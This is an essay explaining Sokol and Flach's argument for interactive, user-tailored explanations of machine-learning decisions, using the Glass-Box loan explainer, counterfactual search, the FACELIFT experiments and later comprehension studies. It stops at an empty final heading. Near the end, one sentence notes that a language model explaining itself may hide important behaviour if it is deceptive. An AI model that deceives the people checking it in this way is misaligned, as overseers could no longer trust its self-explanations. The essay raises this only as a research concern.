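# Kacper Sokol's argument that one explanation does not fit all

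## What do Sokol and Flach object to, and what do they propose?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on how to explain to people why a computer system produced a particular output. Most of it now deals with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A bank might train a machine-learning model on old loan records and use it to predict which new applicants will repay their loans.

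Suppose the model gives an applicant a bad score and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what she could change before she applies again. The loan officer using the system wants to know whether the recommendation is sound enough to act on. The engineer who built the model is looking for faults, such as a score that drops when an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. All three would ask for an explanation, but one that suits the applicant could be useless to the engineer.

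How easily the bank can answer depends partly on the model. Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and deep neural networks are the usual example. A small decision tree is easy to follow because it is a branching series of questions (does she earn more than £1,000? does she have other loans?), and anyone can trace the branch that ended in a refusal. An ante-hoc explanation is read directly from the model that made the prediction, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, often by fitting a simpler model that imitates it. The post-hoc approach lets the bank use whatever model predicts best, but the imitation may misrepresent the original, and the applicant cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it does. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, think this risk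 rules out post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions.

Either route can produce a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the prediction to change. One example is "If you had earned twice as much, the model would have approved your loan." The applicant can understand this short statement without knowing how the model works. However, it describes the model's behavior rather than causes in the world, so doubling her income would reverse the prediction but might not make her a safer borrower.

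### The argument

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, computer scientists then at the University of Bristol, argued that no single explanation can serve everyone who needs one, and that the person who receives an explanation should be able to reshape it. The journal KI – Künstliche Intelligenz published the article as a discussion paper. Sokol and Flach had built a prototype, a talking loan explainer named Glass-Box, and had collected informal comments on it, but they ran no controlled experiment, so their case rests mainly on argument.

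The argument begins with the explainee, the field's term for the person who receives an explanation. Explainees differ in what they know, so a medical student and a patient need different accounts of the same disease. They also differ in what they want the explanation for, and one person's purpose can change. Someone applying for a loan may first want to know how to get it, and later whether the bank treats women worse than men.

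Most methods make no allowance for this. They return one explanation, optimised for a measure the designer fixed beforehand, and the explainee can't question or change it. Sokol and Flach count several of the best-known techniques among these one-shot, or static, methods, including LIME and SHAP, which both estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Their earlier paper, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), gives the example of a system that always lists the strongest factors for and against a prediction, when the person wants to know about a factor that isn't on the list. If our applicant has just changed jobs and the bank's letter mentions only her income and savings, she still doesn't know whether the new job hurt her application.

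Some static methods could take input from the explainee. Sokol and Flach's main example is counterfactuals, since there are often several changes that would reverse a refusal and the applicant could say which kind interests her. They suggest that designers seldom offer this because an interactive explainer takes a lot of software engineering and researchers have no settled way to evaluate one except through slow and expensive user studies.

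For an alternative, Sokol and Flach look at how people explain things to each other, relying on the work of Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller drew on more than 250 social science publications and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. He found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect one or two causes, not all of them, and are unsatisfied by statistics that come without a cause. Explaining is also social. The explainer tries to close a gap in the other person's knowledge, and the two may discuss or argue about the explanation. Sokol and Flach think the field took up the point about contrast, which helped make counterfactuals popular, but paid relatively little attention to the point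 about conversation.

Sokol and Flach draw on evidence reviewed by Miller. In one of the experiments he reviews, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They told each participant that a listener already knew about George himself, the circumstances of the fight, or neither, and asked why George had done it. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener had not heard. This is good evidence that an explanation should fit the listener, but weaker evidence for dialogue, because participants adapted to what they had learned about the listener beforehand.

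A bank can't solve the problem by telling everyone everything, either. In another study that Miller describes, Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student spent either 3 or 31 hours a week studying, and asked them to predict his grades. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about the student, the study hours had less effect and the predictions moved towards the middle. So somebody has to select what an explanation includes, and Sokol and Flach think it should be the explainee.

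### Why ask the user?

The other option is for the system to work out in advance what each explainee needs. That means modelling the person's background knowledge and mental model, the internal picture that someone has of how a system works. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, describe what this involves. The designer has to collect data about the explainee, which costs the explainee effort unless the data already exist, and which may intrude on privacy. (Their example of sensitive data is an IQ score, which a system might use to judge how complicated an explanation to give.)

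Sokol and Flach would rather let the explainee say what she wants to know. When the applicant says "leave my income out of it, what else could I change?", she reveals what she cares about, and the system can act on it at once without anyone having had to predict her question. They expect this to make personalisation feasible and the process less frustrating. They use "personalisation" to mean changing an explanation, or the process of explaining, to answer one person's questions. They distinguish it from collecting a user's preferences once and building them into the data or the settings, which doesn't require an interactive system.

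Sokol and Flach admit that letting the explainee ask questions removes only part of the difficulty. A system that leaves out what she already knows, for instance, still needs some record of what she knows, and they do not expect a general solution to that problem soon. Relying on questions also has a drawback. The applicant can rule out her income because she guesses that it matters, but she may never ask about the length of her employment if she has no idea that the model uses it.

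### Interactive systems and interactive explanations

The most important distinction in the article is between an interactive system, which lets the user choose, browse or ask about explanations whose content stays fixed, and an interactive explanation, whose content the user can change. If the bank's website lets our applicant hover over a chart of factors, switch from the chart to a written summary, or open a second chart made by a different method, then in Sokol and Flach's words, "the system is interactive but the explanation is not." The explanation is interactive if she can exclude her income and get a new counterfactual that uses something else.

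They use the distinction to sort earlier work. Kulesza and colleagues built an email classifier that showed people which words counted for and against each category. Users who disagreed could adjust the weights of the words, a process the designers called explanatory debugging. Through this interaction users change the model, and the explanation is there to help them change it well.

Krause and colleagues built a tool for exploring a finished model, in which users can plot how its predictions vary with a chosen feature and try out different values for a single case. Weld and Bansal sketched an idealised tool in which the user moves between several kinds of explanation. Sokol and Flach find Weld and Bansal's case for such a tool persuasive but insufficient, because the user can pick a technique or manipulate a display but cannot tailor the explanation itself. They also object that different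 methods can give contradictory reasons for the same prediction, and that Weld and Bansal did not say what the user should do then.

Work on the theory of explanatory dialogue comes closest to what they want. Madumal and colleagues devised a protocol for such conversations, in which the person receiving the explanation can also dispute a decision or the reasons for it, and tested it on collections of text. Schneider and Handali named three properties of an explanation that a designer could let people adjust: its complexity, the information it includes, and its presentation. They found personalised explanation largely absent from existing research. Sokol and Flach add that hardly anyone had turned these theories into working tools. In a table of 21 earlier works, Schneider and Handali credit Sokol and Flach's own system, as it stood in 2018, with adjustable complexity and presentation but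 not with a choice of features. This is a little awkward for Sokol and Flach, because their 2020 article emphasises choice of features most.

The line between the two kinds of interaction is less sharp than the article suggests. Sokol and Flach say Google's What-If Tool allows some personalisation because users can edit a case and see how the prediction changes. Krause's tool offered much the same thing, but they class it as interactive only in its presentation. A "what if?" question is probably best treated as a borderline case, because the user picks the hypothetical but the system only reports a prediction and does not adapt an explanation to the user's requirements.

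Even so, the distinction matters for evidence. People may benefit from talking with an explanation system, from changing what the explanation contains, or from both. An experiment with a chatbot that recites fixed explanations on request can test only whether talking helps. Miller notes that the social exchange need not take place in words, since a person can ask by clicking on part of a picture and get a picture back.

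In the article's own example, the user alters an explanation without words. LIME can explain why an image classifier labelled a photograph "dog" by dividing the photograph into segments and estimating which of them influenced the label most. The software draws the segments around patches of colour, so they often cut across parts a person would name, such as an ear or the tail. Sokol and Flach propose that the user first merge and split segments until they match meaningful parts of the dog, and only then ask which parts mattered. This changes the units used in the explanation but not the classifier. It also limits what the user can learn, since someone who merges the ear with the rest of the head can no longer find out whether the ear alone would have been enough for the label. A loan applicant might likewise regroup ages or incomes into bands that mean something to her.

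### What should be adjustable?

Sokol and Flach take their list of adjustable properties from the Fact Sheets, a checklist they had drawn up so designers could describe any explanation method in a standard way. The checklist covers what a method applies to, how people operate it, how usable and safe it is, and how its designers validated it. The loan examples below illustrate the five properties that matter most here.

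| Property | What varies | Example with a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the explanation concerns a prediction, the model or the data | The applicant asks why the bank refused her, then asks what sort of past borrowers the training data contain |
| Scope | How many cases the explanation covers | She moves from her own refusal to all applicants who already have two loans |
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | She stops looking for a way to get the loan and asks whether a different sex alone would have changed the result |
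| Complexity | How much detail it gives, and how technical it is | She hears "too many open loans"; the engineer gets every condition on that branch of the tree |
| Context | What it states about the conditions under which it holds | The bank adds that the answer is the same for anyone with her record who earns between £750 and £1,000 |

The clearest problem with a preset measure of quality is that people use explanations for different purposes. The Fact Sheets compare a counterfactual about an applicant's age with one about her number of active loans. She can pay off a loan and reapply but cannot change her age, so a sensible designer would rank the counterfactual about loans higher. Someone checking the bank for age discrimination would want the one about age ranked higher.

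The properties can also conflict. For example, an explanation should tell people something new, but it should also make sense in terms of what they already believe, and Sokol and Flach had not explored how to balance the two. They also want designers to warn people when an explanation suits only one purpose. Sokol and Flach based the list on a survey of other researchers' criteria and on their experience with their prototype. It is a reasonable guide for designers, but it doesn't establish which adjustments people would use or which would help them.

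### The IBM paper with almost the same title

Readers can easily confuse the article with *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, an IBM Research paper that appeared a few months earlier (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019). It starts from the same observation and also uses a loan as an example. It presents a free software toolkit, AI Explainability 360, with eight explanation methods and a short series of questions for choosing among them. A loan officer gets a method that finds similar past applicants, a rejected applicant gets one that picks out the factors behind the decision, and a bank executive gets a simpler model that approximates the whole system. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues note that in practice a data scientist would usually choose the method.

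Arya and colleagues state that their toolkit concentrates on static explanations. They also define an interactive kind, in which people drill down or request other types of explanation until they are satisfied, but by Sokol and Flach's standard much of that would make only the system interactive, not the explanation itself. IBM's scheme matches a method to a role, so two rejected applicants get the same method. If one can't raise her income and the other can't pay off his debts, they need different answers from that method, and Sokol and Flach want each of them to be able to say so.

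### Counterfactuals and the law

Counterfactuals suit this plan because the explainee can adjust them in an obvious way, by naming the features that may or may not appear in the "if" part. Sokol and Flach say counterfactuals are also popular because they comply with the "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how such a system used their data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. EU law thus permits counterfactuals without requiring them, and the judgment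 does not oblige companies to let people alter the explanations they get.

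## How does Glass-Box let a person reshape an explanation?

Glass-Box is a device that lets people ask questions about a loan decision. Sokol and Flach built it on Google's AIY Voice Kit, a do-it-yourself kit for voice-controlled gadgets, and added a web page where users can type their questions instead of speaking and read back the conversation. The decisions come from a decision tree trained on 13 of the attributes in the UCI German Credit data, a public collection of loan records that labels each borrower a good or bad credit risk.

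The user plays the part of an applicant. Sokol and Flach (2018), in *Glass-Box*, describe ten printed cards, each with a fictional applicant's details and a QR code that loads them into the device, so users don't have to recite personal information. The user can change a detail ("I am 27 years old, not 45"), hear the decision and then challenge it.

A language module works out what kind of question the user has asked and which features it mentions. A logic unit turns this into restrictions on the features that a counterfactual may or must use. The program then searches the tree for the shortest counterfactual that meets them and puts the result into a sentence. Much of this depends on notes that Sokol and Flach added to the data by hand. Sokol and Flach (2019) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions* that the notes describe each feature in plain language and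 record whether an applicant can act on it and whether it is a protected attribute, such as gender or race. A user can therefore also ask for a counterfactual that she could act on.

### Why a decision tree?

Sokol and Flach chose a decision tree mainly because they could check the explanations against it. Every counterfactual corresponds to a branch, so they could confirm that each one was true of the model and that the search had missed none. One tree can also supply other kinds of explanation, such as a picture of the whole model or a similar past case, without the contradictions that arise when a tool combines separate methods. However, the Glass-Box they demonstrated offered only counterfactuals.

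In *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements* (2018), Sokol and Flach argue that showing applicants the bank's decision tree works only when the tree is small. In a large tree, the reason for a refusal is a long string of conditions, and the applicant can't tell which of them made the difference. A counterfactual can be short even when the tree is deep.

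### The questions

The following tree is invented for illustration. It has three splits, and the first is whether the loan runs for 24 months or less.

- If it does, an applicant over 25 gets "good" and anyone else gets "bad".
- If it doesn't, an applicant with savings over £500 gets "good" and anyone else gets "bad".

Our applicant is 23, wants to borrow for 36 months and has £200 in savings, so the tree classifies her as "bad". The table lists the questions she can ask and the answers she would hear.

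| Question | Restriction on the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | None, so the shortest counterfactual wins | Savings over £500 |
| "Why despite savings?" | Must not use savings | A loan of 24 months or less and age over 25 |
| "Why given age?" | Must use age | A loan of 24 months or less and age over 25 |
| "Why given age and despite loan length?" | Must use age, must not use loan length | No such counterfactual exists |
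| "What if I were 30?" | No search, because she supplies the change | Still "bad" |
| "Is the decision fair?" | Must use a protected attribute | Glass-Box flags age |

"Despite" removes every counterfactual whose "if" part contains the named feature, and "given" removes every one whose "if" part lacks it. If she repeats a question, Glass-Box gives the shortest answer she hasn't heard yet, and it tells her when there are none left. If she kept asking "Why?", she would get the savings counterfactual, then the one with loan length and age, and then a message that the list is finished.

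In Glass-Box, "Why given my age?" means that age must be among the things that change in the explanation. A person who asks this might well mean the opposite, that her age is fixed and she wants to hear about something else. The label "(partially-)fixed" also changed meaning during the project. The 2018 demonstration paper uses it for a counterfactual that leaves a feature out, while the 2020 article uses it for one that has to include the feature.

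"What if?" works differently because the tree classifies the altered applicant. She can also ask this question about a counterfactual, such as the version of herself who is 26 and wants a 24-month loan. If she asked "What if I had no savings?", she would learn that the answer would still be "good". This lets her test whether an explanation still holds when other details change, which matters because a counterfactual is only guaranteed to hold for the one person it describes.

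Some answers from the real data were odder than these. In one example from Sokol and Flach's 2019 workshop paper, the model refused an applicant who would have got the loan with more than £100 in a savings account, or with no savings account at all. The model refused another applicant £836 but would have approved £663 or less, or anything between £883 and £1,285. An applicant might take the higher range as advice to borrow more, but an engineer would recognise a fault, since a bank has no obvious reason to refuse £836 and approve £900.

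### The fairness check

Sokol and Flach mark certain features, and combinations of features, as protected. When a person asks "Is the decision fair?", Glass-Box searches for a counterfactual that uses one of them and reports unfair treatment if it finds one. On the German Credit data, Sokol and Flach found a decision that would have changed if the applicant had been a man instead of a woman.

In the invented example, the check flags age because one of the two counterfactuals mentions it. But the applicant has already learned that being 30 would not have helped her. The workshop paper defines disparate treatment as a case where changing a protected attribute affects the outcome, so on a strict reading she hasn't suffered it. The model does use age in other cases, since it would refuse her a 24-month loan that it would give to a 26-year-old. But if she hears only that the decision was unfair,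 she will probably conclude, wrongly, that the bank turned down this application because she was young.

The check can also miss discrimination. Suppose the bank replaces age in the tree with years in the current job. Young applicants would still do worse, since few of them have held a job for long, but no counterfactual would include age, so the check would find nothing. The check covers one person at a time, so it cannot show that the model refuses women more often than men. It also misses any protected attribute that the builders forgot to mark.

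### How the search works

To find counterfactuals, Glass-Box compares the leaves of the tree, the end points where it gives a prediction. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Desiderata for Interpretability*, turn every split into a yes-or-no condition. They then describe the path to each leaf by marking each condition as true, false or "does not apply", the last of these for conditions that the path never tests. The distance between two leaves is the number of conditions on which they disagree:

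$$d(a,b)=\sum_j |a_j-b_j|$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if condition $j$ is true on the path to leaf $a$ and 0 if it is false. The formula resembles the L1 distance, which sums absolute differences. According to the 2020 article, a feature that appears on only one of the two paths contributes zero.

The rule makes sense because the nearest leaf with a different prediction is often adjacent in the tree, but a leaf on a distant branch may also need only one change if the two paths have little in common. However, the applicant can fail a condition that is not on her path.

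| Condition | Applicant's leaf ("bad") | Long loan, high savings ("good") | Short loan, over 25 ("good") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months or less | False | False | True |
| Age over 25 | Does not apply | Does not apply | True |
| Savings over £500 | False | True | Does not apply |
| Distance from applicant's leaf | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes she needs | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both "good" leaves are at distance 1, although one of them requires her to change two things. The distances would be right for a 30-year-old with the same loan and savings, who already meets the age condition. The leaf distance is a minimum because it counts only the conditions that everyone in the applicant's leaf would have to change, and leaves out any others she fails.

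The papers from 2018 and 2019 don't explain how Glass-Box deals with this. *Conversational Explanations* describes the distance as encoding how many changes are necessary, and *Desiderata for Interpretability* treats the changes required for a path as the changes required for a person on it. The software may have checked each candidate leaf against the applicant's details before answering, which would be an easy fix, but the papers don't describe that step. A 2026 survey of explanation methods for robots, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, still gives the simplified account, describing the matrix of leaf distances as a measure of how much an individual case must change.

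*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), which extends the same questions to image classifiers, offers a way to fill the gap. The method fits a decision tree that imitates a neural network's predictions for altered versions of one photograph. The tree's features are segments of the photograph, each either visible or blacked out. For each leaf, the method finds the version that reaches it with the fewest segments blacked out, so any segment the path doesn't mention stays unchanged. For a loan, the equivalent would be to construct the borrower at each leaf who differs least from the applicant, then count the differences. At the short-loan leaf, that borrower is over 25 and wants a 24-month loan, which gives the correct count of two.

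One of the LIMEtree examples is a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, which the network labels "tennis ball" with 99.56% confidence. A user can ask what would have to change for the label to become "golden retriever" given the ball. LIMEtree blacks out two other segments, and the network then answers "golden retriever" with 91% confidence. (In this question "given" means that the ball stays, so even Sokol and Flach use the word both ways.)

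Other researchers also choose counterfactuals by counting changed conditions. The method in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) takes training records that the tree classifies differently from the case being explained and ranks them by similarity. It then picks the records whose rules require the fewest changed conditions and shows the user both the records and their rules. A loan applicant would see a real past applicant who was approved, which may be easier to picture than a list of thresholds.

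### Which counterfactual should come first?

Even a correct count of the changes needed can leave ties. If our applicant were 30, she could get the loan with one change, either having more than £500 in savings or borrowing for 24 months or less. Sokol and Flach leave open which of these Glass-Box should mention first. They list several possible tie-breakers, including a fixed penalty for each feature, the accuracy of the leaf and the number of training records that fall into it. A designer would choose all of these in advance, which is what they object to in one-shot explanations. A leaf with many past borrowers gives a well-supported prediction, but the applicant may still be unable to find another £300. Sokol and Flach would rather let the explainee set the order, directly or through her questions.

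In *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (2023; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2025), Sokol, Small and Xuan suggest comparing the routes to different counterfactuals as well as the counterfactuals themselves. They call the set of all routes from a person's present situation to a different decision the "explanatory multiverse". Someone who can't get a loan now might take a full-time job or go to university. Either could lead to approval later, but choosing one may rule out the other. Other steps help on both routes. If two counterfactuals are otherwise equally good, the person may prefer the one whose early steps keep more of the alternatives open.

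To measure this, Sokol and colleagues define the opportunity potential of a route as the share of it that also brings the person closer to another counterfactual. Let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be the changes she needs to reach counterfactuals $a$ and $b$, written as vectors with one number for each feature. Then

$$l_{a,b}=\frac{z_a\cdot z_b}{z_a\cdot z_a}$$

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 cut to 1. (The paper prints a minus sign before the fraction, but this must be a slip, because a route would then score 0 against itself and the paper's own examples give 1.) Suppose that $a$ requires £400 more in savings, while $b$ requires £300 more and a shorter loan. The formula gives (400 × 300) / 400², or 0.75. The first £300 she saves brings her closer to both, and the last £100 helps only with $a$.

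FACELIFT, a program written for the paper's experiments, follows chains of real records instead of straight lines. It links each record to its 20 nearest neighbours and finds the shortest routes to the five or ten closest records that have the better prediction, called counterfactuals. It then recommends the route with the highest opportunity potential. A route counts as helping with another counterfactual for as long as the remaining distance to it keeps falling. In the paper's loan illustration, one counterfactual is a single short step away, but reaching it brings the applicant no closer to the others. A four-step route scores 0.63, the best of the three, because its first two steps also lead towards another counterfactual.

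Sokol and colleagues compared FACELIFT with three existing methods on six data sets. One was German Credit, where a small neural network had predicted a bad rating for 257 people.

| Method | Average distance to the counterfactual | Average opportunity potential |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| GrowingSphere | 1.68 | 0.36 |
| FACE | 2.16 | 0.31 |
| FACELIFT, choosing from 5 | 2.40 | 0.61 |
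| FACELIFT, choosing from 10 | 2.54 | 0.65 |

FACELIFT had the highest opportunity potential on all six data sets, but its counterfactuals were also the most distant. Sokol and colleagues call the extra distance small, which is fair compared with FACE, the earlier method that FACELIFT extends, but Prototype's counterfactuals were less than half as far away. As the pool to choose from grew, opportunity potential soon stopped improving much while distance kept increasing, so they recommend keeping the pool small.

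The size of FACELIFT's lead is hard to interpret because the experiment scored counterfactuals on a quality that FACELIFT selects for and the rival methods do not. The rival methods' alternatives also had to be at least one unit apart, while FACELIFT's were the next candidates on its list. If those candidates were close together, one route could approach several of them at once, which would raise the score.

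The German Credit test also let features change in either direction, so a route could pass through the record of a younger borrower. FACELIFT can put a higher penalty on an unwelcome change, such as an increase in savings for someone who finds it hard to save, but the right penalty varies from person to person and would often have to come from the user. The experiments involved no users, so it is unknown whether applicants would accept a longer route to keep more options open.

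## What went wrong when people used it, and what are the risks?

Sokol and Flach collected comments on Glass-Box from six AI experts at the 2018 IJCAI artificial intelligence conference and 11 visitors to a local research festival open to the public. They approached only people who had already shown an interest in the device, and kept the sessions informal, with a few prepared questions to fall back on.

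Most participants enjoyed asking the device questions aloud. Some found its voice "slow", "unnatural" and "clunky", and a few of these turned the voice off and read the answers instead. Answers sometimes turned into a monologue, mostly because Glass-Box repeated the user's own conditions. But many participants said that the personalised explanations gave them the information they were looking for, which the default explanation had not.

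Comments like these can help a designer see what to fix, which is what Sokol and Flach wanted them for, but they are poor evidence that personalisation works. Nobody tested what the participants had understood, and the article doesn't say how many of the 17 held each view. People who walk up to a talking gadget are also a friendly audience. Everyone heard the default explanation first, so some of the satisfaction may have come from getting a second answer. A control group given a randomly chosen second explanation would have helped to separate that effect from the effect of personalisation.

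### Arguing with the machine

The most common worry was that people could not "argue" with Glass-Box or "convince" it that a decision was wrong and that the explanation missed the complexity of their case. Some participants also disliked its stock reply to anything it couldn't handle, "I cannot help you with this query."

When our loan applicant says "despite my savings", she changes the explanation, but the refusal stands. Suppose she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. If the tree has no feature for future income, no question she asks can bring the contract into the discussion. Sokol and Flach planned to add a formal argument dialogue, which would turn many of the user's objections into further restrictions on the explanation. That might produce more convincing explanations, but it wouldn't let her overturn the decision. To do that, she needs a person at the bank with the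 power to change it, or a model that can learn from her objection. Sokol and Flach note that many models can't be refined this way after training.

They also wanted to reverse the roles by having the machine question the user, find out what she had misunderstood and correct it. Later work on explanation as a social practice builds on their article and takes this idea much further. On this view, adapting an explanation to a person's preferences is not enough, because the person and the machine have to build the explanation together. For example, a job seeker whose software recommends an odd combination of training courses may want a justification so she can challenge the advice, or she may want help following it. She may not know which until the conversation is under way.

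The explainer therefore has to keep checking how much the other person has understood. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, pairs who could not monitor each other during a joint task made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. In the theory, the explainer has a goal, $G$, for what the other person should understand, and an estimate, $M$, of what she understands so far. The explainer acts to close the gap between $M$ and $G$, and both can change during the conversation. The theory leaves open how a machine should infer $M$ from her reactions or measure the gap. Glass-Box had no such loop and never checked whether its answers had made sense. Even a perfect loop would only help people understand the decision, but the visitors who wanted to argue were asking for a say in it.

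### Stretching an explanation too far

Sokol and Flach noticed that people tended to apply an explanation of one case to other, similar cases. They attributed the danger to the decision tree, which encodes no causes. That explains why it's a mistake to think extra savings would make someone a safer borrower. But applying an explanation to a similar case can be a mistake even when causes aren't involved. In the invented tree, our 23-year-old applicant could get her 36-month loan by having more than £500 in savings. The same savings wouldn't help a friend of the same age who wants a 24-month loan, because approval for short loans depends on age.

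The researchers' remedy was to state each explanation's limits clearly and let people test their hunches with "What if?" questions. But the researchers had already told users before the demonstrations that the explanations did not apply to other cases, and people generalised anyway.

Sokol then studied such misreadings with colleagues at RMIT University in Australia. In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring two kinds of comprehension: whether people understand what an explanation tells them and whether they know what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) then ran an experiment with 200 people in the UK. Each participant saw four explanations of predictions about a person's risk of disease. All four were faithful to a simple model, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which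 adds up weighted features. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that the explanation settled and one that it did not.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants answered correctly with a chart showing how two features affected the prediction, 68% with a ranking of features by importance, 53% with a counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation. Participants did worse when the explanation didn't give enough information. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but on average they chose it fewer than twice. The chart and the ranking were the easiest explanations to understand, but also among the most misleading. Participants did best on the "cannot infer" questions with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that a counterfactual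 doesn't show how important its features are. Guessing among the three possible answers would have got 33%.

People who misread the feature ranking or the model itself were also more confident than those who recognised the limits, but Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence for counterfactuals. The experiment used only one statement of each kind per explanation, so some of the differences between explanations may come from how the statements were worded.

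Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that disclaimers are enough to prevent this, because an explanation leaves out far too much to list. They also doubt that free exploration is enough, citing Glass-Box as an example, because users who explore on their own may never come across the thing they need to know. This is a notable concession from Sokol, whose earlier article relied on the explainee to steer the explanation.

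Their alternative is to pair each explanation with a second one that corrects its likeliest misreading. Suppose a feature ranking shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. He may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual can show him that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might make him think that blood pressure and exercise mattered most, and the ranking corrects that. To choose such pairs, the paper defines the information gained from adding explanation $Y$ to explanation $X$ as

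$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount the two share. The overlap should be small, so that the second explanation adds something, but above zero, so that people can connect the two. The paper suggests ingredients for these measures, such as the number of features shown, but it calculates no values and reports no user study.

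In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation didn't answer a question, the participants rarely noticed and usually made up an answer from plausible assumptions. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most to the original score. Seeing three kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably help, because people settled on a favourite and either treated the others as confirmation or ignored them. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told them what was wrong with their first reading.

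Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and shows one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either how much each feature contributed to one applicant's score or a set of ICE curves, which plot how the score would change as one feature varies. One group had no chatbot, one had a version that only stated the explanation's limits, and one had the full version. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often they recognised that an explanation could not answer a question.

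| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot also adds a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The people with the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. They spent longer on the study than the group without a chatbot, about 16 minutes against 10, so extra practice may account for part of the gain. The two chatbot groups took about the same time, which makes the benefit of the second explanation more convincing. The experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence against that design comes only from the nine interviews. The experiment also left out counterfactuals, the only kind of explanation that Glass-Box gave.

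These results support half of the 2020 argument. By a rough count, 77.5% of the questions people typed went beyond the explanation they were shown, so one explanation was clearly not enough. But people often didn't realise that the explanation didn't cover their question, so they had no reason to ask for a different one.

### When explanations contradict each other

If two Glass-Box explanations seem to contradict each other, the model is at fault, because both explanations come straight from the tree. The odd advice about savings accounts is an example, which the user can report and the bank can fix. Sokol and Flach point out that with a post-hoc method, the same contradiction could come from a bad model or from a bad imitation of a good one, and the user can't tell which.

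Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that designers should build models people can understand from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) disputes the claim that black boxes predict better in high-stakes decisions, questions whether they are ever necessary there, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for not trying to build an interpretable model.

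Sokol and Flach accept more of a trade-off. They think deep neural networks are more powerful than decision trees, but see no way to explain the networks without some kind of proxy. They planned to draw every explanation from a single tree that imitates the black box, as LIMEtree does. This should reduce contradictions between explanations, but the tree can still misrepresent the black box, and a user who sees only consistent answers has less reason to suspect that it does.

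For a loan model with 13 features, Rudin's advice looks sound, since a bank can at least try a simple model and compare its accuracy. But following it won't stop people from misreading explanations. Every explanation in the 2023 experiment came directly from a transparent model, and only half of the participants correctly judged a statement about the model when they could see all of it.

### Does the system need a picture of the user?

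People in conversation leave much unsaid, such as what a follow-up question refers to. Sokol and Flach thought an explainer needs some picture of the user's mental model to handle this. Glass-Box had a very crude one. It tracked which features the user had mentioned and announced when the subject changed.

Sokol and Flach did not expect a full picture of the user soon, but large language models have made one look more realistic. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should build a picture of the user over several turns of conversation and use it to help her understand the model. The picture can be implicit, as when the model keeps track of the fact that she doesn't know any string theory, or it can be an explicit record of what she understands. The model also takes the initiative. For example,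 a chess program could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quieter positions, and set puzzles just beyond her current ability. Sokol and Flach's approach relies on the user to ask, so a model that takes the initiative could help the applicant who never thinks to ask about the length of her employment.

Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples but no experiment, and they acknowledge the method's limits. It depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behavior in a deceptive one, so for high-stakes safety work they prefer to inspect a model's internals directly. The model's representation of the user could also change its answers in subtle, unwanted ways. Evaluation is hard because the user's replies are part of the method and no two conversations go the same way.

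Glass-Box explained a separate decision tree, so anyone with access to the tree could check its answers. In Kim and colleagues' proposal, the language model explains itself, so the user has no such check unless researchers examine the model's internals at the same time. Checking an explanation becomes harder when a language model plans and acts over many steps. Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi (2026) find in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that existing interpretability methods, developed mainly for static models, have trouble with decisions that build on one another.

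### Answers that give the model away

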